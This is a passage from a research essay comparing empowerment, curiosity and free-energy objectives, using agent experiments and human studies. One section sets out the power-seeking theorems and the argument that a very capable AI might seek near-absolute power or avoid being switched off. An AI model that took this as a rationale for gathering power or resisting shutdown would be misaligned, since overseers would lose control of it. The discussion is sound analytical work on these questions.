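Here q is the probability the guesser assigned to the action the agent actually took. With the faulty buttons, an untrained guesser that gives each button 0.5 yields an estimate of zero. One that gives the matching button 0.8 yields 0.48 bits, and the best possible guesser, which gives it 0.9, yields the true 0.53. The bound can't exceed the true information. But an unfamiliar place may get a low estimate only because the guesser hasn't learned about it yet, which could keep the agent from going there.

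Skill discovery applies the same idea to whole patterns of behaviour. In *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018), Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues gave a simulated robot a randomly chosen skill number and trained a separate network to identify the number from the states the robot visited. The robot earned more reward when the number was easier to identify. With 50 skills, the states can carry at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of information about the number.

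### What trained agents learned

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell lists results from agents trained on approximations or variations of empowerment. In grid worlds, they used keys, blocked lava and escaped predators. In simulated bodies, they learned to run, hop and do flips, and one system learned to open doors. Eysenbach's robots developed some skills that solved standard movement tasks, although they had never received the reward for those tasks.

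This is good evidence that an agent can learn useful behaviour without an outside score. It is weaker evidence for empowerment in particular, because the list includes several different objectives. The door-opening system, for example, aimed to reach as wide a variety of states as possible. Cannell also says that the worlds were simple and that many of the agents already had an accurate model of how their world worked.

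The objective also doesn't separate useful skills from useless ones. A robot could score as well by holding 50 slightly different poses as by learning 50 ways to walk, provided the second network could tell the poses apart. A developer who wants the robot to run forwards still has to pick out that skill. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an overview also called *Empowerment*, noted more generally that an agent maximising empowerment won't seek a goal where its empowerment would be low.

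### Why evolution might favour it

Natural selection gives an organism very little guidance during its own life, because it can't learn from a mistake that kills it. Klyubin and colleagues doubted that a species could evolve the right behavior for every situation through deaths in a small population. They suggested that evolution might instead have given organisms a general measure of how well things are going, which they could use immediately. Their examples were sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person, each of which gives its owner more options.

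Reproduction comes too late to guide a child's learning, and Cannell thinks it is also too distant to plan for. At 100 brain cycles a second, a newborn who will reproduce at about age 32 would have to plan 10¹¹ steps ahead. He therefore expects that evolution favoured empowerment as a nearer goal.

Salge and colleagues state this idea as the behavioural empowerment hypothesis. It holds that, without specific goals, evolved organisms "behave as if they were maximising their empowerment". In a stronger version, the brain would calculate empowerment, but they don't propose that for animals. They also say that the research so far isn't conclusive.

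The "as if" version is hard to test. A hungry or frightened animal has a specific goal, so its behaviour doesn't count against the hypothesis. Most successful animals stay alive and avoid traps, but many other theories predict this too. The best tests are cases where empowerment differs from biological usefulness, and Klyubin and colleagues describe one. Suppose an animal lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash of light that its own eyes detect. Empowerment favours keeping both the eyes and the flash, even if neither helps the animal survive. If they use energy and bring no benefit, natural selection should remove them.

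Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) later suggested in *Keep Your Options Open* that a measure of this kind might show the direction in which an animal's senses and limbs tend to evolve. They based this on simulated scenarios.

### What the power-seeking theorems assume

Instrumental convergence is an argument for empowerment that doesn't depend on evolution. Steve Omohundro proposed an early version of it for AI in 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later argued that because some means are useful for a wide range of goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

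Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. (Turner also argued that genes can't locate learned concepts.) Suppose the left path of a fork leads to one permanent outcome, and the right path leads to a choice of three. If we assign four different rewards to these outcomes in every possible order, the best outcome is on the right in three quarters of the arrangements. A patient agent that plans perfectly goes right in all of those, even if it has no innate liking for choice.

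They define an agent's power in a state s as its average ability to get what it might want:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The average is over possible reward functions. V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward that the agent could expect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent could not influence. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

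Power in this sense is related to empowerment but not the same. If rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose among N permanent outcomes has a power of N/(N + 1) and an empowerment of log₂ N bits. Going from one outcome to three raises its power from 0.5 to 0.75. Going from three to a thousand raises its power only to 0.999, although its empowerment rises from 1.58 to almost 10 bits. A perfect planner would still usually prefer the thousand if it lost no reward by pursuing them, but a modest loss could outweigh the gain. This is a stronger argument for avoiding traps than for accumulating options without end.

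The theorems also assume that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent knows which one it is in and plans perfectly. The environment must have a suitable symmetry, such as a larger set of options that contains a copy of the smaller one. Some of the results also require an agent that cares about its long-run average reward. "Most reward functions" means most of the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, as in the fork. Developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them, and an agent rewarded only for being switched off would do best by getting itself switched off. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory from perfect planners to learned behaviour.

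An agent may not pursue power even when it would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. He accepts that most people seek some money and power, but very few want to rule the world. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. People rarely have that chance, so the theorems may be a better guide to the motives of a very capable AI than to human motives.

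### Scores that don't reflect real control

An agent can sometimes raise its empowerment without gaining any useful influence. Cannell gives the example of a text-based world with an "echo" command that repeats whatever the agent types. If the agent types 20 characters from an alphabet of 27, it controls

20 × log₂ 27 ≈ 95 bits

of its next observation. By this measure, the echo command could be worth far more than a key that opens every door in the game. A mirror has a similar effect, since it lets an agent see the result of every small movement. Cannell notes that people find mirrors unusually fascinating, especially in virtual reality.

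His solution is to measure the agent's influence on the state of the world instead of on its observations. This should help with the mirror, because a reflection is only a small part of the world. But the world also includes text on screens and the position of every pebble on a beach, and an agent that counted all differences equally could gain a great deal of empowerment from being able to move pebbles. Someone therefore has to decide which differences matter. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* includes a "sensor" that selects the parts of the state an agent seeks to control. In an animal, evolution would have to make that selection. If it selected food, bodies and faces, the result would look much like Byrnes's list of innate drives.

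Too much control can also make the measure useless. In a maze of 100 cells, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead can reach every cell from wherever it stands, so its empowerment is always log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and it has no reason to prefer one place to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". The real world is much larger than a maze, but the example shows that a longer horizon doesn't always make empowerment a better guide.

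The formula also assumes that an agent could carry out any sequence of actions. Some string of characters that a person could type today would transfer billions of dollars in cryptocurrency to them. Nobody could work out what to type, but the string isn't especially long, so the formula treats the money as almost as available as the person's own savings. Cannell suggests counting only states that the agent is likely to be able to reach, which requires the agent to have a realistic model of its own abilities. That model would also have to represent the fact that unplugging the agent ends its influence, even if its program continues to produce commands.

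Cannell thinks these problems matter little for AI safety because any powerful AI will have to solve them anyway. This is reasonable for an AI that needs a good estimate of its own influence. But an AI could plan well for a particular goal without calculating a general score for its options, so he can't assume that a robust version of empowerment will appear by itself.

### Options that nobody uses

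A person with $100 can choose among thousands of purchases, but has far fewer options after buying dinner. An agent that cared only about empowerment would buy the dinner if it needed food to stay alive or if the meal might lead to a useful contact, but not just to enjoy it. Byrnes agreed with another commenter, Charlie Steiner, and objected that an AI trying to empower him would want him to accumulate resources and never spend them.

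Cannell accepted that a long-term outlook favours saving over spending. He suggested that the AI could discount the future at the same rate as the person it was helping, so that it allowed some immediate spending. This would reduce the problem, but it would also weaken his main argument, since plans for different goals resemble one another most when agents are patient. If someone discounts the future by 1% a day, a reward a year away has less than 3% of the weight of one today:

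0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.026

Such a person has little reason to build up options for the distant future.

### Whether people want empowerment or fun

Cannell derives many human values from empowerment. Knowledge makes actions more effective, and wealth and health increase the number of things a person can do. Status matters because much of anyone's influence on the future depends on other people. He thinks video games are fun because they give players an exaggerated sense of growing control. He also cites research on how people play games, though this is evidence about behaviour and doesn't show where the motive came from.

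Byrnes said this claim could mean two things. People might have an innate desire for empowerment and learn during their lives that status and fun help them get it. Or they might have separate innate desires for status and fun, which evolution favoured because they tended to increase empowerment. He had no objection to the second version but strongly opposed the first, because people and animals play and explore long before they could know that it will be useful. People want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, he argued. Most people would still want to spend an evening with friends even if it brought no useful connections.

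Cannell replied that he mostly meant the second version. Empowerment is too complicated for a brain to calculate, so evolution supplied simpler approximations such as curiosity and fun. But people learn to value money so quickly that he suspects they also have a more direct sense of empowerment.

This reply brings him much closer to Byrnes. If fun, curiosity and status each have their own innate reward, there could be as many innate drives as Byrnes thinks. Empowerment might then explain why evolution produced those rewards, but it would no longer be what the brain rewards or what the person wants. The reply also fits poorly with Cannell's view that children learn to seek status because it gives them more control.

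Cannell responds to the objection that fun is an end in itself by saying that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people value. He would have an AI learn people's more immediate wishes from human data and use empowerment for the rest. This division makes sense for planning, since someone who doesn't yet know what they will want in 20 years has good reason to keep their options open. But every year has later years beyond it, so the long-term part can't determine when to stop saving and enjoy something. That has to depend on the immediate wishes, which empowerment doesn't describe.

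The two also disagree about how much the remaining values matter. Cannell says the values furthest from empowerment are the least robust and the most likely to change as technology changes people. Byrnes replies that those values determine the kind of future that people would use their power to create.

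## Curiosity as an objective

Cannell lists curiosity among the motives that evolution may have used to approximate empowerment. But researchers have defined curiosity in several ways, and an agent that is curious in one sense can spend all its time on something that an agent curious in another sense would ignore.

### Four definitions

Novelty is the simplest thing to reward. A program counts the agent's visits N(s) to each state s and pays a bonus such as

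r = β/√N(s)

where β sets the size of the bonus. The first visit earns β and the hundredth earns a tenth of that. Exact counts are useless to an agent that sees through a camera, because it almost never gets the same image twice. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes "pseudo-counts", which replace the tally with a statistical estimate of how familiar a state is.

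Prediction error, or surprise, rewards the agent when its model gets something wrong:

r = −log₂ p(observation)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to what the agent then saw.

Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its world works. If θ stands for the unknown facts, such as the bias of a coin, the reward is

r = average of log₂ [p_after(θ) / p_before(θ)]

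with the average taken over the agent's beliefs after the observation. The expected reward equals the mutual information between the next observation and θ.

Learning progress looks at predictions instead of beliefs. It is the improvement in the model's prediction of an observation once the model has learned from it:

r = log₂ p_after(observation) − log₂ p_before(observation)

Suppose an agent throws a die that it knows to be fair. Each face has a probability of 1/6, so every throw gives log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits of surprise, but the agent learns nothing from the throws. Now suppose it tosses a coin and considers every possible bias equally likely. The first toss gives 1 bit of surprise. If the coin lands heads, the agent's estimate of the chance of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which is learning progress of log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits.

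| Objective | Known fair die, each throw | Coin of unknown bias, first toss |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Falls towards zero | β |
| Prediction error | 2.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.28 bits |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0.42 bits |

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that for an ideal learner, expected surprise is the sum of expected information gain and noise that no amount of learning can remove. For example, when the learner predicts the first toss of a coin with unknown bias, the expected surprise is 1 bit, of which 0.28 bits is information about the coin and 0.72 is noise. The expected gain falls to 0.20 bits on the second toss. After 98 tosses, half of them heads, it is about 0.007 bits, although the expected surprise is again 1 bit.

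A die has only six faces, so an agent that seeks novelty soon stops exploring it. A television showing static can trap both an agent that seeks novelty and one that seeks prediction error, because nearly every picture is new and none is predictable. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

### Agents that play without a score

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed versions of both prediction-error and learning-progress rewards in 1991. In the simpler version, an agent learns a model of its world and is rewarded when the model predicts badly, which leads it towards things it doesn't yet understand. To keep the agent away from pure noise, he then suggested rewarding reductions in the error instead. He later described the same idea in terms of compression. An agent that discovers a pattern can store its past observations in fewer bits, and it is rewarded for the bits it saves.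 In PowerPlay, a further design, the agent also invents its own problems.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, thought that nobody had a practical way to compute learning progress. They kept prediction error but changed what the agent had to predict. Their example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It will never predict each leaf's position, so an agent rewarded for errors in the raw image would watch the leaves forever. Their method has three steps:

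1. One network looks at two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. To do this, it learns a summary φ of each image.
2. A second network takes the current summary and the action, and predicts the next summary, φ̂.
3. The agent's reward is (η/2)‖φ̂ − φ‖², the squared error of that prediction, scaled by a constant η.

The movement of the leaves doesn't help the first network guess the action, so the summary should leave it out.

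Pathak and colleagues tested the method in two video games. In a maze of nine rooms from the game Doom, the agent earned a single point for finding a vest, which took about 350 steps by the best route from the farthest room. With the curiosity reward, it needed far fewer interactions to reach the goal. In Super Mario Bros., curiosity was the only reward, and the agent still got through a significant part of the first level. It then explored later levels faster than an agent that started from scratch.

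In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They withheld the signal that a game had ended, since it can reveal that dying is bad. With Pathak's summaries, the agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. With summaries from a network with fixed random weights, they did so in 70%. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. The agents generally avoided dying because it returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies became so long that the emulator broke down.

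Beating random play is a weak test, and in some games, such as Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity worked as often as it did because game designers guide players by putting something new ahead of them, so progress and novelty tend to go together. Jobs and forests aren't designed this way, so these results don't show that curiosity alone would produce useful behaviour there.

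The same researchers tested the noisy TV problem in a maze with nine rooms and a reward only at the far end. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. Pathak's summaries didn't prevent the slowdown because they are meant to include what the agent's actions affect, and here the agent's own action changed the picture.

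Several later methods try to avoid the trap. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues reward an agent for errors in predicting a fixed random network's output for the current image. The network always gives the same output for the same image, so the reward fades as images become familiar, even when the next image is unpredictable. The method did better than the average human at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, without human demonstrations. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) instead learns similar summaries for neighbouring frames, which averages out the static on a television screen.

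### Measuring what an agent has learned

Learning progress became easier to estimate with models that learn "in context", adjusting their predictions to their input without changing their weights. Elmoznino and colleagues hide each observation in turn from such a model and measure how much worse it predicts everything that came later. The drop in accuracy is the agent's reward for making that observation.

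One of their tests was Mastermind, in which a player works out a hidden colour code from feedback on guesses. In the ordinary game, an agent trained to seek surprise did about as well as one trained on the task. The researchers then made one colour unreliable by having the game replace it with a random colour before giving feedback. The surprise-seeking agent did worse than random guessing, while agents trained on learning progress or on the new reward still did well.

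This is good evidence that the distinction between surprise and learning matters in practice. The method approximates information gain well when each result depends only on the action and some fixed hidden facts, as in Mastermind. But most of what animals do also changes what happens next, and Elmoznino and colleagues prove that in such settings no reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions always equals information gain.

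### Language-model agents

Language models learned most of what they know from text that developers chose, which shows that a system can acquire a great deal of knowledge without choosing what to learn. Developers now also use them as agents that search files, run programs and carry out experiments, and noticing something unexpected would often help in this work.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would use complete solutions left where they would come across them. In 97.5% of attempts at everyday tasks such as managing email, one agent saw documentation for a command that would display the solution, but it used the command in only 0.5%. On terminal tasks, agents found the solution in about 80% of runs and opened or used it in 37–50%. More reasoning raised one model's rate of use on the terminal tasks from 11% to 37%. Giving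 agents a special tool for editing files made them less likely to investigate what they had found.

An agent might also ignore a file labelled as the solution because using it looks like cheating, so the results don't measure curiosity alone. Engländer and colleagues do have some evidence for their interpretation. The instructions that made agents investigate most also gave the best results on the original terminal tasks, which contained no planted solutions. The three models they tested were not the most capable available, and stronger ones may behave differently.

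Some researchers add a curiosity reward while training the language model. *CDE* (2025) gives a bonus for answers to which the model assigns low probability, and caps it at a fraction of the task reward so that the model doesn't learn to write improbable nonsense. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly rewards unlikely reasoning steps. These bonuses encourage variety, but a model can produce improbable reasoning and answers without learning anything about the world.

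In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) want to reserve the word "curious" for agents that meet four conditions. Such an agent predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions from what happens, chooses actions for what it expects to learn, and retains the improvement once the observations are no longer in its input. An agent that just tries many different answers doesn't qualify, nor does one that stores notes on its failures but never uses them to decide what would be most informative to try next. For open-ended curiosity, the agent must also decide what to investigate. The conditions largely follow earlier work by Schmidhuber, a co-author.

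According to Amayuelas and colleagues, a few systems do meet the four conditions. WorldLLM keeps a list of plain-language hypotheses about how its environment works, tests them and revises them. It worked best when its reward was prediction error. Learning progress is a better objective in theory, but it did worse because it was hard to estimate. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes a more modest use of uncertainty, in which an agent looks up information about an unfamiliar phone app when it is unsure how the app works. This is a sensible way to finish a task, but the agent learns about the app only for that purpose.

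### Is curiosity a means to empowerment?

Cannell argues that curiosity serves empowerment because an agent that knows nothing can't yet move towards states that give it more control. It can't predict what its actions will do, so it has to learn how its own body works, and then how the world works, before it can control either. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he writes that intelligent agents "first seek to be surprised, then to control, and finally to exploit".

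He also points out an apparent contradiction. Curious agents often seek surprise, but an agent with more control over its surroundings generally meets less of it. The two buttons that light the wrong lamp 10% of the time are an example. Even after the agent learns of the fault, each press gives it an average of 0.47 bits of surprise. Repairing the fault would reduce this to zero and raise the agent's empowerment from 0.53 bits to 1 bit. An agent that seeks empowerment should therefore repair the buttons, but one that seeks prediction error should leave them broken.

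Most of this conflict disappears if curiosity means information gain. An agent that has learned how often the buttons fail learns nothing from further failures, so it has no reason to preserve them. Curiosity and empowerment can still reward different behavior when knowledge gives no control. Information gain would reward an agent for studying a distant star, but empowerment would do so only if the knowledge later helped the agent do something.

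Cannell cites several attempts to combine the objectives. Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues (2021) divide an agent into two competing parts, one that looks for surprising situations and another that tries to make them predictable, so the second practices controlling whatever the first finds. Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2022) mix both aims. Nicholas Rhinehart and colleagues (2021) treat them as two ways to reduce uncertainty, since an agent can learn what state the world is in or put the world into a state it knows.

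These designs show that an agent can usefully have both motives. They don't show that curiosity follows from empowerment, because the designers of the first two built in the search for surprise separately. For curiosity to arise from empowerment alone, an agent would have to understand that its estimate of its control is poor and that exploring would improve its control. Cannell says this probably requires a realistic model of itself. A newborn doesn't have one, so it would need the innate curiosity that Cannell already accepts.

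### The free-energy account

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that perception, curiosity and the pursuit of goals all come from one principle. On his account, an organism has a model of the hidden causes s of its observations o, and beliefs q(s) about what those causes are. It acts to keep down a quantity called free energy:

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − log p(o)

The first term, which is never negative, measures how far the organism's beliefs are from the best beliefs it could hold given what it observes. The second is the surprise of the observation. Perception lowers the first term by changing beliefs, and action lowers the second by changing what the organism observes. Danijar Hafner and colleagues (2020) developed a related theory in which an agent updates its beliefs to fit the world and also acts to make the world fit them. Cannell cites this theory as a way to unify curiosity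 with empowerment.

An obvious objection is that an organism that avoids surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston's answer is that an organism's model includes expectations about its own body, such as being warm and fed, so starving in a dark room would be very surprising. When the organism plans ahead, it chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

G = −(expected information gain) − (average log probability of the outcomes under its preferences)

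Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and an animal can look from a branch before it moves. Looking gives it 1 bit of information. Looking again would give it none, so the animal is no longer curious, and its preference for food determines what it does.

The formula combines the two motives but doesn't explain where the preferences come from. Researchers can choose preferences to fit an animal's behaviour, which makes the general principle hard to test. The preferences may have to come from innate drives, as may the choice of what an empowerment-seeking agent tries to control.

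Reducing uncertainty also differs from gaining empowerment. An agent in a sealed room where nothing ever changes can predict everything but has no empowerment.

### Byrnes's separate drive

Byrnes thinks curiosity is a separate innate drive. He reverses Cannell's order by arguing that a curious person can come to want power in order to find things out. Many other drives can lead to the same desire through instrumental convergence, so on this view the brain doesn't need a built-in reward for empowerment.

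He also doubts that curiosity alone could produce a human mind, because a curious agent can be curious about anything. It might study the shapes of pebbles, or spend its time mentally running Rule 110, a simple rule that produces endlessly complicated patterns by repeatedly updating a row of black and white cells. He therefore expects a second innate drive, to pay attention to people, built from circuits such as those in the brainstem that respond to faces and speech.

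Rewarding learning progress solves the noisy TV problem but not this one. Static contains nothing to learn, but an agent could keep making real progress on the patterns of Rule 110 without ever learning anything useful. Cannell thinks empowerment avoids the problem because mastering patterns in one's head gives no control over the outside world. He is right about this case, but an agent that seeks empowerment has its own distractions, such as the echo command.

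Cannell also considers the speech circuits secondary. He argues that infants hear so much talk that any competent learner would learn to model it, and that an innate detector would at most speed this up. Language models support his view of what a general learner can extract from language once it has the data. They are weaker evidence about what a child would attend to, because developers chose what the models learned from, while a child has to choose whether to attend to a voice or to pebbles.

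## Testing these objectives against human behaviour

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell says that empowerment and its variants explain human behaviour better than task reward, even in games that keep score. To test this, researchers need a setting where they can record everything a person does and calculate each action's value under each objective. Video games are good for this because a program can log every move.

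### How researchers compare objectives

Most of these studies record people playing a game and compute each objective from the recordings. Some researchers then give every player a total for each objective and ask whether players with higher totals got further. Others try to predict individual choices. If option i is worth uᵢ for its empowerment and vᵢ for its novelty, a common rule is

P(choose i) ∝ e^(a·uᵢ + b·vᵢ)

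The researchers look for the weights a and b that make the recorded choices most likely. A weight of zero means the objective doesn't help predict what people do. If a is 0.38 and two options differ by one unit of empowerment but are otherwise equal, the player takes the one with more empowerment 59% of the time.

With either method, the results depend on which differences the researchers count, just as an agent's empowerment depends on what it can perceive.

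### Empowerment and task reward

Cannell's evidence comes from *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, in which Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) computed the objectives from the behaviour of artificial agents and tested whether agents with high totals played more like people. They used seven agents in each of three Atari games and five in Minecraft, a game of exploring and building. Some agents had trained on the game's score, some on curiosity and some on both. One acted at random and one did nothing.

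To make the calculations manageable, Matusch and colleagues shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They measured an agent's similarity to people by counting the distinct images that both had seen and dividing by the number that at least one had seen. They also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions. The table shows how strongly each objective correlated with similarity to people across all 26 pairs of agent and game.

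| Objective | Shared images | Jensen–Shannon measure |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Variety of images seen (entropy) | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.66 |

On the main measure, empowerment did no better than task reward, so Cannell's claim holds only for the "variants", variety and information gain, which are closer to curiosity than to control. On the second measure, all three objectives beat task reward, so support for his claim depends on how one measures similarity.

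The results also depend on how one computes the objectives. Matusch and colleagues tried four formulas for information gain. Three correlated with human similarity at about 0.8, but the fourth, which counted repeated events as new evidence, correlated at −0.36. They preferred a formula that counts each event once, because the games are nearly deterministic and so agents learn little from a repeated event. They measured empowerment as the influence agents actually used, whereas Klyubin defined it as the most influence they could have used.

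The agent that did nothing also inflates some of the correlations, because it had no empowerment and saw almost nothing that people saw. In the Atari game Breakout, the correlation between empowerment and human similarity falls from 0.93 to about 0.32 when this agent is left out, while the correlation for task reward falls only from 0.74 to 0.69. Six agents are too few for a reliable estimate, but most of empowerment's apparent success in this game reflects the fact that people do something rather than nothing.

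None of the agents was very similar to people. The closest match in Breakout shared 3.5% of its images with the human players, and the closest in Minecraft shared 0.004%. This is partly because the Atari agents played for 100 million frames and the people for about 250,000. Matusch and colleagues also didn't know what instructions the people had received, so some may have been trying to score points.

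Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, avoided this problem by recording people who had no set goal. They analysed 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults playing Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game, for up to 20 minutes. Players learned what the buttons did but saw no score. The researchers counted achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, without telling them.

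Players who experienced more variety and more empowerment tended to reach more achievements, but information gain showed no such relationship. Variety rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that seeking variety may be more useful early in exploration and seeking control more useful later.

These correlations are partly built into the measures. The researchers defined a state mainly by what the player was facing and carrying. Making a pickaxe counts as an achievement, and it also adds to variety because the new object in the player's inventory creates a new state. Total empowerment was a sum over states, with untried actions contributing little, so it also tended to rise as players did more. Information gain was an average per step, so it did not tend to rise simply because players did more.

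In the same study, the researchers rewarded an artificial agent for achievements and for staying healthy, but not for control. It still ended up with more empowerment than the children, so a high empowerment total can be a by-product of doing well.

The children's speech suggests that they often had more concrete aims. One said "I need meat!" and another wanted to get a tree. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often reached more achievements, with a correlation of 0.8. This was an exploratory analysis of very few children, and better players may have had more to say about their plans. Still, wanting meat or wood can explain much of what players do, without assuming any general objective.

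### Choosing what leads to more choices

The best evidence for empowerment comes from a much larger study of individual choices, *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023). It analysed 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, who made almost 4.7 million attempts to combine elements. Players start with earth, fire, water and air, and combine elements in pairs to discover up to 720 others. The game gives no rewards beyond these discoveries.

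Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it could help to make. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to one. Players don't know these numbers, so the researchers trained neural networks on the meanings of words and part of the game's list of combinations, and used them to estimate the rest. They compared each combination a player chose with a random one available at the time.

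The best model gave empowerment a weight of 0.38 and uncertainty, which favours elements the player has rarely used, 0.22. Players were also more likely to continue after creating elements with many uses. When the researchers took those uses into account, players were less likely to continue after a recent run of successes, so they weren't continuing just because they enjoyed success.

However, a combination has to work before it can lead to others, so players may mainly have been choosing combinations that seemed likely to work. To test this, the researchers compared each successful choice with a random successful combination, and each failure with a random failure. Empowerment still predicted choices, but with a weight of only 0.08. At that weight, players would pick an option one unit higher in empowerment 52% of the time. This analysis used the game's true list of combinations, so the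 two weights aren't directly comparable. Still, it suggests that the separate effect of empowerment is small, though statistically clear because the data include millions of choices.

Brändle and colleagues then ran two smaller versions of the game. In one, 97 people saw ordinary names and pictures, and in the other, 98 people saw nonsense names and scrambled pictures. The elements combined in the same way in both. The weight on empowerment was 0.30 in the first version and −0.05 in the second. This is good evidence that people use what they know about the world to guess which things will be useful. Without that knowledge, even someone who wanted more options couldn't tell where to find them.

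The experiment doesn't show that people want options for their own sake. Both smaller versions paid 10 cents for every new element, so players who cared only about money had good reason to make elements with many uses. In the unpaid game, someone who enjoyed seeing new things and planned a step ahead would make similar choices. Byrnes's proposed drive to pay attention to people could also draw players to "human", which leads to elements such as "love" and "ninja".

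### Learning and distraction

Other experiments test whether people seek learning progress, which should keep them away from things they can't learn. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people guessed which foods various monsters liked. Three of the four families of monsters followed rules of increasing difficulty, while the fourth chose its food at random. After some practice with each family, people had 250 turns in which they could choose which family to guess about.

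For each family, the researchers calculated a person's success rate over the last 15 attempts and how much that rate had changed between the earlier and later attempts. For more than 70% of people, a model that used both measures predicted choices better than a model that used either one alone. About 64% of participants whose choices depended mainly on learning progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought difficulty.

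People did not generally seek learning progress, though. The average weight on it was close to zero (0.08 in one group and 0.06 in the other), with standard deviations above 0.6, so many people must have avoided families on which their performance was changing. Learning progress helped to predict what individuals did, but some sought it and others avoided it. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* warns that averaging over people who differ can obscure the mechanisms behind their exploration.

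Half the participants were told to learn as much as possible about all four families and expected a test. They spent 37% of their turns on the random family, compared with 23% for participants who could do as they liked. Someone preparing for a test has a reason to keep working at whatever they understand least, and nobody had told them that the random family was impossible to learn.

Young children show a similar mixture of motives. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) studied 102 children who guessed where cartoon characters were hiding and could switch characters whenever they liked. The children tended to choose characters that were newer to them and whose hiding places they could expect to get better at guessing. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*,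 Poli and colleagues found that people stayed longer in an environment while they were learning more from it.

Researchers still disagree about how to calculate progress. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) argues that any change should count, whether up or down. If the monsters suddenly changed their tastes, a person's success rate would fall, and a formula that rewards only improvement would lead them to switch tasks just when there was something new to learn.

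A more recent experiment put people in a version of the noisy-TV problem. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analysed the behaviour of 57 people who moved between pictures by clicking one of three disks. A short path of six pictures led to a reward. Partway along, one disk led into a set of 50 other pictures, where two disks led to another picture at random and the third led back to the path. Participants had to find a reward five times. They knew there were three rewards, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the experiment was set up so that each person would keep finding the same one.

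Participants who had found only 2 francs had good reason to keep searching, and they did in every later round. But they kept returning to the random pictures, even though a learner seeking information gain would have lost interest. Some people who had already found the 4-franc reward also kept exploring there. Most participants could draw much of the route to the reward afterwards, so they weren't simply lost. A model that rewarded novelty predicted their choices better than models that rewarded information gain or surprise.

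Modirshanechi and colleagues didn't test empowerment, but we can calculate it for their pictures. On most of the path, the three disks lead to three different places, so one-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Among the random pictures, two of the disks have the same effect, which reduces it to 1 bit. An agent seeking one-step empowerment would therefore prefer the path, so participants' behaviour counts slightly against this simple version of the objective.

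The task may have encouraged people to seek novelty, because a better reward might have been hidden somewhere unfamiliar. *Novelty is not surprise* reports a similar advantage for novelty in another multistep task, but notes that people asked to draw an accurate map might do better by seeking uncertainty. Such results may depend on which strategy suits the task as much as on what motivates people.

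### Control with and without a goal

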